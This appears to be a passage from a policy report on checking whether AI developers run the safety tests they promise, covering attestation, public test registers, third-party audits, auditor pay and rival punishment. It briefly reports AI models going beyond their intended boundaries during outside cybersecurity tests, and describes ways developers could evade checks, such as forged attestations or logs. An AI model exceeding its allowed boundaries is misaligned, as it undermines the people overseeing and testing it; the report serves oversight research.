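Enclaves have also had security flaws. Most published attacks aim to steal secrets from someone else's computer, but a developer that tests its own model may own the computer and be able to take it apart. In October 2025 academics used an attack called TEE.fail, with equipment costing less than $1,000, to read data passing between a processor and its memory and extract signing keys that let them forge attestations. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring developers to run attested tests in a data centre that they don't control. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the risk, but they depend on the software being correct. Anthropic proved the security of FlashProve's protocol with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but it does not promise that the software matches the protocol exactly.

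### Registering tests in advance

Outsiders can spot a missing run only if they know how many runs to expect. *Evaluation Cards* would have developers declare their unreported runs, but this relies on the developer's honesty. If the developer instead announces its tests before running them, anyone can compare the announcement with the results. A scheme for AI developers could work like this:

1. Before testing, the developer posts an entry in a public log that it cannot edit. The entry contains the hash of the model, the list of promised tests, their settings, the number of runs and the date when the results are due. For a secret test, the entry contains a hash of the questions.
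2. A regulator then publishes a random number, which determines the model's random choices in every run.
3. The enclave includes the number of the log entry in each result it signs.
4. On the due date, anyone can count the results. If the developer registered three tests with five runs each, there should be 15. A run that failed for technical reasons needs an entry that explains why.
5. When the developer releases a model, it publishes the model's hash. If the hash is not in the log, the developer has released a model without registering any tests for it.

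The random number stops a developer from running a test privately until it gets a lucky score and then registering that run. The developer can still use practice runs to learn roughly how the model will do, but it can't choose the outcome of the official run. Sable already uses a similar method, in which the customer supplies a number that determines the model's random choices.

This would make a skipped test much easier to detect. Suppose observers notice 95% of missing results and wrongly accuse 2% of honest developers, for instance because they overlook an explanation in the log. These figures are illustrative, like those in the running example, where a developer gains 4 by skipping a test. To deter skipping, the loss from being flagged would have to exceed 4/(0.95 − 0.02), or about 4.3, compared with about 8.9 when observers rely only on missing reports.

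The 95% applies only to tests that the developer registered. A developer that could choose which tests to register could rehearse them all and leave out the ones it expected to fail. The list of tests to register therefore has to come from the developer's safety framework or from a regulator, and be fixed before the developer has a model to rehearse with.

### What happened with clinical trials

Medicine has used this approach for two decades to keep unwelcome results from going unpublished. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that weren't registered before enrolling patients. A 2007 American law also required the results of many trials to be posted on a public website, generally within a year of completion.

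*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were legally due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The law allowed fines of about $10,000 a day, but the regulator had not fined anyone.

Registration did not make the other 36% report, but nobody could have counted them without it. It also let researchers check whether scientists had changed a trial's main outcome after seeing the results. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 published trials and found that fewer than half had been adequately registered. Of the adequately registered trials, 31% showed some discrepancy between the registered and published main outcomes.

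AI tests would be easier to monitor than medical trials in one respect, because one person could follow the entries of all twelve developers that publish safety frameworks, while the medical register covers thousands of sponsors. But an AI developer can secretly rehearse many of its tests overnight, which a drug company can't easily do with a trial of hundreds of patients. A register of AI tests would therefore be better at exposing missing results than at showing whether a developer had trained its model for tests it knew were coming. Secret questions would help with the second problem, as long as the developer never sees them and the auditor registers their hash before testing.

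## Checking by independent auditors

A third-party audit is an independent check of a developer's safety claims that uses non-public information, such as test logs, records of computer use and interviews with staff. Finding out what a company left out usually requires access to this inside information, because a public register of tests helps only with developers that use it, and a signed result doesn't show omissions.

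An auditor looking for skipped tests has to check the developer's own work. Most outside groups that test AI models instead run their own tests, which show what a model can do but not whether the developer kept its promises. A model could do well on those tests even if its developer had skipped half of the ones it promised to run.

### What the auditor does

Brundage and colleagues set out a general process for auditing AI companies. Adapted to skipped tests, it could work like this:

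1. Scope: the auditor lists every test the developer promised, using the framework in force when testing began, and every version of the model that customers or staff can use.
2. Access: a contract gives the auditor the test logs, the records of release decisions, the right to interview staff, and the compute records, which show what the developer's chips were doing and when.
3. Matching: for each promised test, the auditor looks for a log, a compute record from the same dates and a result.
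4. Interviews: the auditor asks the people who ran the tests what they ran, how long they had and what they left out.
5. Sampling: once the developer has handed over its records, the auditor picks some tests at random for closer inspection.
6. Re-running: the auditor repeats the sampled tests on the stored model with the same settings, and checks that customers are getting the same model.
7. Reporting: the auditor states what it examined, what it found and what the developer would not show it. The developer can correct factual errors, and its objections go on the record.
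8. Follow-up: the findings apply only to the model and settings that the auditor examined, and they lapse when either changes significantly.

An audit has to cover more than a company's best-known model. Companies also run internal research models and special versions for particular customers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about the best-known model and still miss a riskier system.

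Compute records can help auditors detect invented tests, because a real test would have used chip time. But these records are hard to keep well. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take a company's word about its computing in all but the most demanding audits.

If a developer has no good reason for refusing to hand over a record, the auditor should count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do. The auditor can infer more from a refusal than the public can from a missing report, because the auditor has asked for a particular document that ought to exist.

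An auditor who re-runs a test can confirm the score but not whether the developer ran the test before release. A developer that knew an audit was coming could run the missing test just beforehand. The auditor therefore needs logs with reliable dates, which attestation could supply.

Scores also vary between runs. Suppose a model solved 30 of 100 tasks in the developer's test and 38 in the auditor's. The standard deviation of the difference between two such runs can be as high as 6.5 points, so the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. An auditor that treated every mismatch as misconduct would raise the false-alarm rate, f.

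Different parts of a company need checking at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing decision-making and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing tests at each release, and using automated monitoring for things that can change daily, such as filters. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit.

### How many tests to check

Suppose a developer promised 40 tests and skipped four. An auditor picks 10 at random and recognises a skipped test whenever it examines one. The chance that the developer ran all 10 is 36/40 × 35/39 × … × 27/31, or about 30%, so the auditor has about a 70% chance of finding at least one skipped test.

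| Tests checked, out of 40 | Chance of finding a gap if one test is missing | Chance of finding a gap if four are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 43% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

These figures are upper limits because a real auditor will sometimes accept a false record. If the auditor recognised only 80% of the skipped tests it examined, checking 10 tests would catch the developer with four missing tests about 60% of the time.

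In the running example, a developer gains an illustrative 4 by skipping tests. If the auditor detects skipping 70% of the time and wrongly accuses 2% of honest developers, the loss from being flagged has to exceed 4/(0.70 − 0.02), or about 5.9, to deter skipping. If the auditor checks only five tests, the loss has to exceed about 9.8.

A single missing test is much harder to find, and a developer worried about one bad result needs to skip only the test that would produce it. If skipping that test alone produced the whole gain of 4, checking 10 tests would deter the developer only if it stood to lose more than about 17.

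The auditor can deal with this by always checking the most important tests. Suppose it checks the five most important tests and picks another five at random from the remaining 35. This guarantees that it examines any skipped test among the five most important. But if the developer skipped four of the others, the chance of finding a gap falls from 70% to 48%. The change is worthwhile if a few tests cover most of the danger. The auditor can announce this rule in advance, but not which tests it will pick at random.

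### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that they found no problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
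| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company tells it | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | That its samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; up to several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
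| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; up to several million dollars a year | That nobody has an entirely new way to cheat or has broken well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit would probably miss a skipped test if the company had recorded it as done. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads samples of its logs and checks whether staff followed the release rules. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose negligence and selective reporting of good results. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

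At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any system or decision and sees major training runs as they happen. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company is determined to cheat, and it includes unannounced inspections and tests of the chips for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 could one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

"Frontier AI Auditing" gives three reasons why AI Assurance Levels 3 and 4 (AAL-3 and AAL-4) are not yet feasible. First, an auditor at these levels has to know that it has seen everything, because a small act, such as carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences. Second, the auditor needs information that companies have good reason to protect. Third, it has to keep watching, because a company can change a safety setting moments after an inspection. The paper's target dates for these levels depend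 on large investments starting soon.

An AAL-2 audit may be enough to catch skipped tests in most cases. A developer can skip a test by letting a deadline pass, but to get through an AAL-2 audit it would also have to forge logs and rely on its staff to lie in interviews. Some companies might do that, but it takes more people and carries more legal risk than only skipping the test.

### Paying auditors to look

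An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be less thorough. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as an example of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want a lead auditor to own no shares in the company it audits and to earn the same fee whatever it finds. Even then, the auditor may be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

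In other industries, auditors often have to keep any one client below 10% or 15% of their fees. This would be difficult in AI. An auditor that worked only for AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and only twelve developers publish safety frameworks.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to argue that paying auditors for each violation they find would fail. In the model, a government licenses private regulators, which inspect AI companies and can slow down any that they catch being unsafe. Each regulator chooses to be careful or careless. Being careful costs a regulator 1 unit and, in the paper's main example, gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless regulator catches none.

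The companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only if the regulator is careful. The model compares two ways for the government to pay the regulator:

- A bounty, which it pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe company.
- "Vigilant" pay, which the regulator always receives unless it misses an unsafe company.

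With a payment of 1.2, which the paper uses in its main example, the regulator's profits are as follows.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant pay, careful | Vigilant pay, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The result follows from the last row. Under a bounty, a careful regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it finds no violations and earns nothing to cover its costs. It does better by being careless, and the companies then become unsafe. A larger bounty would not help, because a careful regulator would still find no violations. Under vigilant pay, a careful regulator earns 0.2 for deterring the companies, while a careless one loses its payment because it misses the unsafe ones.

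Vigilant pay works only if the payment exceeds 1/(1 − p²), where p is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company and the extra cost of being careful is set to 1. This threshold is 1 when p is zero and about 1.33 when p is 50%.

The other rows show the limits of vigilant pay. If companies are always safe, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one, so regulators may grow complacent. If companies are always unsafe, being careful is not worthwhile either, because the regulator loses its payment too often. In Bova and colleagues' model, a much higher payment could fix this, but regulators would then also slow companies down when the risks were low.

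The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the government can force every company to accept a regulator and eventually discovers the violations that a regulator missed. It also assumes that companies can tell whether a regulator is careful before they act. Its 50 companies and 50 regulators learn by copying whoever is doing well. A market with twelve developers and a few auditors may not behave as the model predicts.

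Because the model matches companies with regulators, it also leaves out a problem that worries many critics of auditing, which is that companies can shop around for a lenient regulator. An experiment in India tested what happens when regulators take that choice away from real companies.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants hired and paid their own auditors. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the pollution readings, which suggests that auditors had not taken them all.

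Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to try a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
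3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Duflo and colleagues also found an improvement when they compared the same audit firms' work under both systems, so it did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

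Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, although other evidence from the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating the readings would be less effective if auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency. A government that copied only the random assignment could not expect the same results.

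The experiment supports the idea behind vigilant pay, although it did not test a bounty. Auditors received a fee whether or not they found a violation, and earned more for accuracy. The repeated readings also let the researchers discover what an auditor had missed, which Bova and colleagues had to assume was possible.

### Would it work for AI developers?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. AI has the same basic conflict of interest, and auditors' results may be easier to check. A factory's emissions can change between the auditor's visit and the engineers', but a second team can repeat a test on exactly the same stored AI model.

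With so few AI developers, it would make more sense to repeat part of every audit than to repeat one audit in five. If an auditor examined 10 tests, a second team could re-examine two of them, chosen at random. Suppose an auditor saved $20,000 by approving a test without looking at it. If it had a 20% chance of being caught, getting caught would have to cost it more than $100,000 for honest work to pay better.

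Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of organisations can currently audit a leading AI developer, whereas 42 audit firms were working in the area in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. If there are only three or four auditors, a developer can get to know all of them and may hire their staff.

The greatest difference is in the consequences of a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and Duflo and colleagues think plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable information. If an AI developer faces no consequences after a bad audit, better pay for auditors may produce honest reports without leading to more testing.

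### Audits and evaluations in late 2026

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked on pre-release testing with the American and British government institutes and with private groups such as METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. But these groups mainly tested models and did not audit the company's own tests.

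METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, has come closer to auditing. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it saw internal documents, received written answers to questions and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning. However, METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the resulting post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it.

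In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

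Anthropic has since made an arrangement with METR that goes further than any earlier one. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave the researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools close to what its own risk teams have. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices without permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. With this access, METR could check for skipped tests if it chose to.

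Anthropic's other choice, the consulting firm Accenture, is less reassuring. Accenture was Anthropic's first named evaluator, but Anthropic pays it directly and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do good work, but outsiders would have more reason to doubt a favourable report from it.

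On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

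In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators have much less access than employees. He also points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The published scopes support this point, since they cover topics such as whether models work against their developers and how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. The closest project to an audit for skipped tests is a second one that OpenAI and Transluce intend to start in early 2027, on how test results affect release decisions.

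Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, current staff may now be more cautious when auditors interview them.

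California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how much outside evaluators were involved with a new model, but it does not require them to hire an auditor.

### Secrecy, cost, expertise and standards

Developers have good reasons to worry about showing outsiders their models and their tests for biological weapons. Companies considering a merger limit a similar risk by using "clean teams", whose members can read a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions that those secrets could influence. An AI auditor could limit the risk by working on the developer's premises and dividing the most sensitive material among different people. Auditors can do much of the search for skipped tests using only logs and dates, so most of the team would never need to see a model's dangerous answers.

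Re-running tests also carries the risk that models will go beyond their intended boundaries. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that this had happened during cybersecurity tests by two outside partners. Auditors should therefore run dangerous tests only in an environment at least as secure as the developer's own.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. At $1 million each, the low end of the estimate, AAL-2 audits of all twelve developers with published frameworks would cost $12 million a round. The cost would be harder on smaller developers. A central pool funded by developers according to their size would ease that burden and stop each developer from paying its own auditor.

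Independent experts will probably remain scarce, partly because many people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such stake, and that universities could supply more staff. Accounting firms could check test logs against the list of promised tests, leaving specialists to judge whether each test was sound. But qualified auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a developer could sue them over an honest report. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

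The science of testing AI models is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the setting of the test. This is a serious problem for an auditor asked whether a model is safe. It matters less to an auditor asked only whether a developer ran the tests it promised, although those tests may reveal little about whether the model is safe.

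Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their credentials, much as an American board has done for financial auditors since the Enron scandal. They also warn that the public still tends to believe, wrongly, that a financial audit rules out fraud. An AI auditor that has checked only for skipped tests should say so at the top of its report, because a developer might otherwise advertise the result as proof that its model is safe.

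## Punishment by rivals when breaches are seen imperfectly

AI developers compete again with each new generation of models, so a developer that skips a promised safety test now can lose its rivals' cooperation later. That threat could deter skipping without a regulator. How well it works depends on how much the developer values later rounds of competition and how often rivals mistake an honest developer for one that skipped a test.

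### What repeated play changes

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can respond to what happened before. A trigger strategy is a rule for responding, such as "keep testing until somebody skips, then skip too". Under the harshest version, called grim trigger, a player never goes back to testing. Under a milder rule, tit for tat, a player copies whatever its rival did last.

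Suppose the developers in the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, all use grim trigger and see every skipped test. A developer that keeps testing earns 10 per cycle. If it skips, it earns 14 in the first cycle, a gain of 4, and then 6 in every later cycle, a loss of 4 each time. Losing 4 in every later cycle is worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today, so testing is at least as good as skipping if

4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

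For other payoffs, the threshold is g/(g + c), where g is the gain from being the only developer to skip and c is the surplus from joint testing. The threat is believable because a developer whose rivals all skip earns 6 by skipping and 4 by testing.

This is a simple case of the folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs that gives each of them more than it could secure for itself. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because if every developer expects the others to skip tests forever, skipping is each one's best choice at any δ. Developers therefore need a way to coordinate on testing, which public commitments could provide.

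### Adding missed breaches and false alarms

Suppose now that monitoring is public but imperfect, so every developer sees the same flags and some of the flags are wrong. (Real rivals may each see different evidence, which makes it harder to coordinate a response.) There are N developers, and any flag against any of them ends cooperation for good. Two probabilities matter:

- F is the chance of at least one flag in a cycle when everyone tests: F = 1 − (1 − f)^N.
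- Q is the chance of at least one flag when exactly one developer skips: Q = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − f)^(N−1).

The condition for testing then takes three steps.

1. Let V be the value of being in a group that still cooperates, compared with one in which everyone skips. Each developer gets the surplus c now, and cooperation survives into the next cycle with probability 1 − F. So V = c + δ(1 − F)V, which gives V = c/[1 − δ(1 − F)].
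2. A developer that skips once gains g now, but raises the chance that cooperation ends from F to Q. Its expected loss is δ(Q − F)V.
3. Testing is at least as good if δ(Q − F)V ≥ g. Substituting for V gives

δ ≥ g/[g(1 − F) + c(Q − F)].

With perfect detection and no false alarms, Q is 1, F is 0 and the threshold is again 1/2. The table uses illustrative rates of 30% for detection and 1% for false alarms.

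| Developers | Chance of a false alarm somewhere, per cycle | Average cycles until a false alarm | Lowest δ if any flag ends all cooperation | Lowest δ if only the flagged developer is punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 20 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 11.4% | 8.8 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 5.5 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

With more developers, cooperation is likely to end sooner whatever any one of them does, so each has less to lose by skipping tests. With 26 developers, no δ below 1 is high enough to deter skipping. False alarms matter even more. If f were 5% instead of 1%, collective punishment would fail with as few as five developers, and with twelve it would work only if q were above 86%.

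The last column covers the case where a flagged developer's payoff falls to 6 for good while the others carry on as before. One developer's false alarms then don't reduce the others' payoffs, so N drops out of the formula and the threshold is g/[g(1 − f) + c(q − f)], or about 0.78. In a group of twelve, the others would still wrongly punish an honest developer about every nine cycles.

With two release cycles a year, a threshold of 0.87 means a developer must value next year's payoff at no less than about 76% of this year's. For a threshold of 0.95, the figure is about 89%. A stable company might well be that patient, but one that is short of money or expects the market to change completely might not be.

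### Why honest firms get punished

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in cartels. Cartel members agree to produce less to keep prices high, but each is tempted to produce more in secret. A firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. If the price falls, a member may have cheated, or customers may have bought less.

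In their model, the firms set a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then return to the agreement. If the rule works, nobody cheats, so every price war starts with a fall in demand. The firms can work this out, but they have to fight the price war anyway, because a firm that expected forgiveness would start cheating.

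The same is true of AI developers under the any-flag rule. If the threat is strong enough to make everyone test, every flag is a false alarm, but the developers still have to act on it.

Temporary punishment reduces the harm from these mistakes but deters less. In the running example with perfect detection, one cycle of punishment is never enough, because a loss of 4 in the next cycle matters less than a gain of 4 now. Two cycles are enough if δ is at least 0.62. With the imperfect flags above, five developers and a δ of 0.9, the punishment has to last seven cycles. Each developer's discounted average payoff is then about 9.3, compared with 8.8 under permanent punishment and 10 without false alarms.

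Even so, five developers that never broke the agreement would spend about a quarter of all cycles punishing one another. Each punishment would last three and a half years if a cycle took six months.

A more elaborate rule might not do much better. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found that in some of the best symmetric arrangements in this model, firms use only two levels of output, and two ranges of prices determine when they switch.

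AI developers can target punishment more easily than a cartel can, because a flag for a missing test result identifies a particular company, whereas a low price could be anyone's fault. Other evidence would be less specific. For example, if criminals carried out an attack using an AI model that nobody could identify, rivals would not know whose safeguards had failed.

### What the punishment would be

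In the arrangement described so far, developers punish a breach by skipping tests themselves. This exposes the public to more untested models, whereas the breakdown of a cartel benefits the public by lowering prices. The payoff of 6 when everyone skips includes only the developers' own losses, so a regime could look efficient by this calculation and still be very bad for everyone else.

A narrower punishment would be to exclude the developer from something its rivals share. Askell and colleagues recommend that companies collaborate on research and engineering problems, mainly to build cooperation. Participants could also withhold access to these projects from a developer that skips its promised tests.

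The flaw in permanent exclusion is that an expelled developer has nothing more to lose, so it can skip every test from then on. In the example, it would earn 14 per cycle minus the value of the membership it lost. If membership was worth less than 4 per cycle, it would be better off than the honest members. Membership would have to be worth 8 to bring its payoff down to 6.

Temporary exclusion is more promising if the developer has to keep testing under outside supervision to be readmitted. Suppose again that δ is 0.9, q is 30% and f is 1%. If membership is worth 4 per cycle, five cycles of exclusion are enough to deter skipping. If it is worth 2, exclusion has to last 17 cycles, and if it is worth only 1, no period is long enough. Nobody has estimated what access to shared research is worth to a leading AI company, but it may be small compared with the advantage of releasing a model first.

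Computing resources or jointly built engineering tools would be better things to withhold than warnings about attacks or newly discovered flaws. Such warnings are valuable, but a developer that stopped receiving them would have less safe products, and its users would suffer for its breach. Competitors that agreed to shut out a rival might have to answer to antitrust authorities. They would also lose whatever the excluded company had contributed, so they might be tempted to readmit a useful partner early.

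### Clauses that relax safeguards when rivals lack them

Two leading developers already make some of their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. Both arrangements could work like trigger strategies, although neither company presents its arrangement as a punishment.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version dated 15 April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to a rival's weaker safeguards, subject to four conditions. OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune reported that critics objected to the clause. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since the Hugging Face attack, so a later version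 may differ.

This is a weak deterrent because, if OpenAI stays more protective than the company it is responding to, that company keeps part of its advantage. The conditions are better at limiting the damage from mistakes. Confirming the facts first should reduce false alarms, and a public announcement lets other developers see that OpenAI is responding to a breach and did not commit the first one.

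The clause applies when a rival releases a high-risk system, but tests are how anyone finds out that a system is high-risk. A developer that skipped its tests could therefore leave OpenAI without the evidence it needs to invoke the clause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-resourced team create new biological or chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong as its existing ones and cover more uses. It recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or misusing a model. Anthropic says of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but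 in an appendix it makes commitments aimed at following them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

OpenAI starts with its full safeguards and may relax them after evidence of a rival's failure, while Anthropic adds safeguards after evidence that rivals have them. If outsiders can learn very little, OpenAI has no grounds for relaxing its requirements, but Anthropic also lacks grounds for the confidence that would activate its stronger commitments. Better monitoring would make Anthropic's commitments more demanding in practice if it showed rivals behaving well. Anthropic has also made clear that it may pause development even when its policy does not require it, so its decision need not depend on what rivals do.

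Anthropic made its stronger commitments conditional because it did not want to be the only developer holding back, like the one that earns 4 in the running example. But with twelve developers, conditional commitments can weaken one after another, because each company that relaxes its own gives the others a reason to follow.

### A race with voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models punishment within a race. Two players compete for a prize of 10,000 in a race that takes 100 rounds on average at normal speed. In each round, a player chooses to be safe, which costs 1 and moves it forward at speed 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward at speed 1.5. The players also share 4 in each round in proportion to their speeds. After costs, two safe players earn 1 each per round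 and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one is safe, it earns 0.6 and its rival earns 2.4.

A player that acts unsafely risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. If that risk is 60%, the average payoffs per round, including the prize, are similar to those in the running example.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 61 | 31 |

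Individual and joint interests conflict only when the risk of disaster is between about 0.33 and 0.78. Two unsafe players finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe players, so they do better together if 1.5 times their chance of avoiding disaster is more than 1, which is true when the risk is below about 0.33. If a player thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, being unsafe brings it 4.5 times as much prize money per round, ignoring disasters and the small payments in each round. Being safe is therefore the better choice for that player only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/4.5, or about 0.78. Between the two thresholds, the players would do better if both were safe, but they mostly end up unsafe because they copy whoever is most successful.

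Where the risk in this conflict zone is above about two thirds, a player would choose to be safe if it were certain that its rival would be too. Trust alone could therefore help there, although it cannot in a single round of the running example.

Han and colleagues then let the players make a mutual commitment to be safe before they start. Only a player that commits and then breaks its word can be punished, and the punishment is a loss of speed. They compare two ways of imposing it:

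- Peer punishment: the player that kept its word slows the rival down, at some cost to its own speed.
- Institutional punishment: an outside body slows the rival down, at no cost to the other player.

Under peer punishment, the most successful strategy at moderate risk is to commit, be safe with a rival that also commits, be unsafe with one that refuses, and punish one that cheats. Anthropic's conditional commitments resemble the first part of this strategy. A player gains little by refusing to commit, because its rival then stops being safe too. When the risk is low, openly refusing to commit does best, which Han and colleagues consider desirable because faster development then benefits both players. If players punish every unsafe choice, including those by players that never promised to be safe, they suppress this useful risk-taking.

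Peer punishment works best when the punisher loses little speed. In one case, the punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to reduce its rival's by 1, leaving a cheat at speed 0.5. In another, the punisher also loses 1, which reduces a safe player's speed to zero, and some players that make false commitments can survive. Players can also commit, behave safely and leave the punishing to others. With twelve developers, each would have a strong reason to do that.

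An institution avoids this problem because it is not in the race. In the model, institutional punishment produces results similar to peer punishment, and again works better when players can choose whether to commit. It is less effective in the conflict zone when it removes only 0.5 of a cheater's speed, which slows the cheater to the speed of a safe player.

The model assumes that the punisher sees every breach. If the punisher noticed only 30% of them, a punishment of 1 would reduce a persistent cheat's average speed from 1.5 to 1.2, which is still faster than an honest player's. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would slow down players that kept their word. Its results therefore support voluntary commitments backed by penalties only where somebody can reliably detect breaches.

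The conflict zone is probably too narrow as well. In the model, an unsafe player loses its own gains in a disaster, but the public is not harmed. If the calculation included harm to other people, society would prefer safe development at risks well below 0.33. The freedom to refuse a commitment, which Han and colleagues see as protecting innovation, would then be less attractive.

### How people respond to an unsafe rival

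These models assume that players retaliate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a game with the same speeds and round payoffs. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs, each playing a company. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize, but the more often that player had chosen to be unsafe, the greater their chance of losing everything. Each player could see the other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

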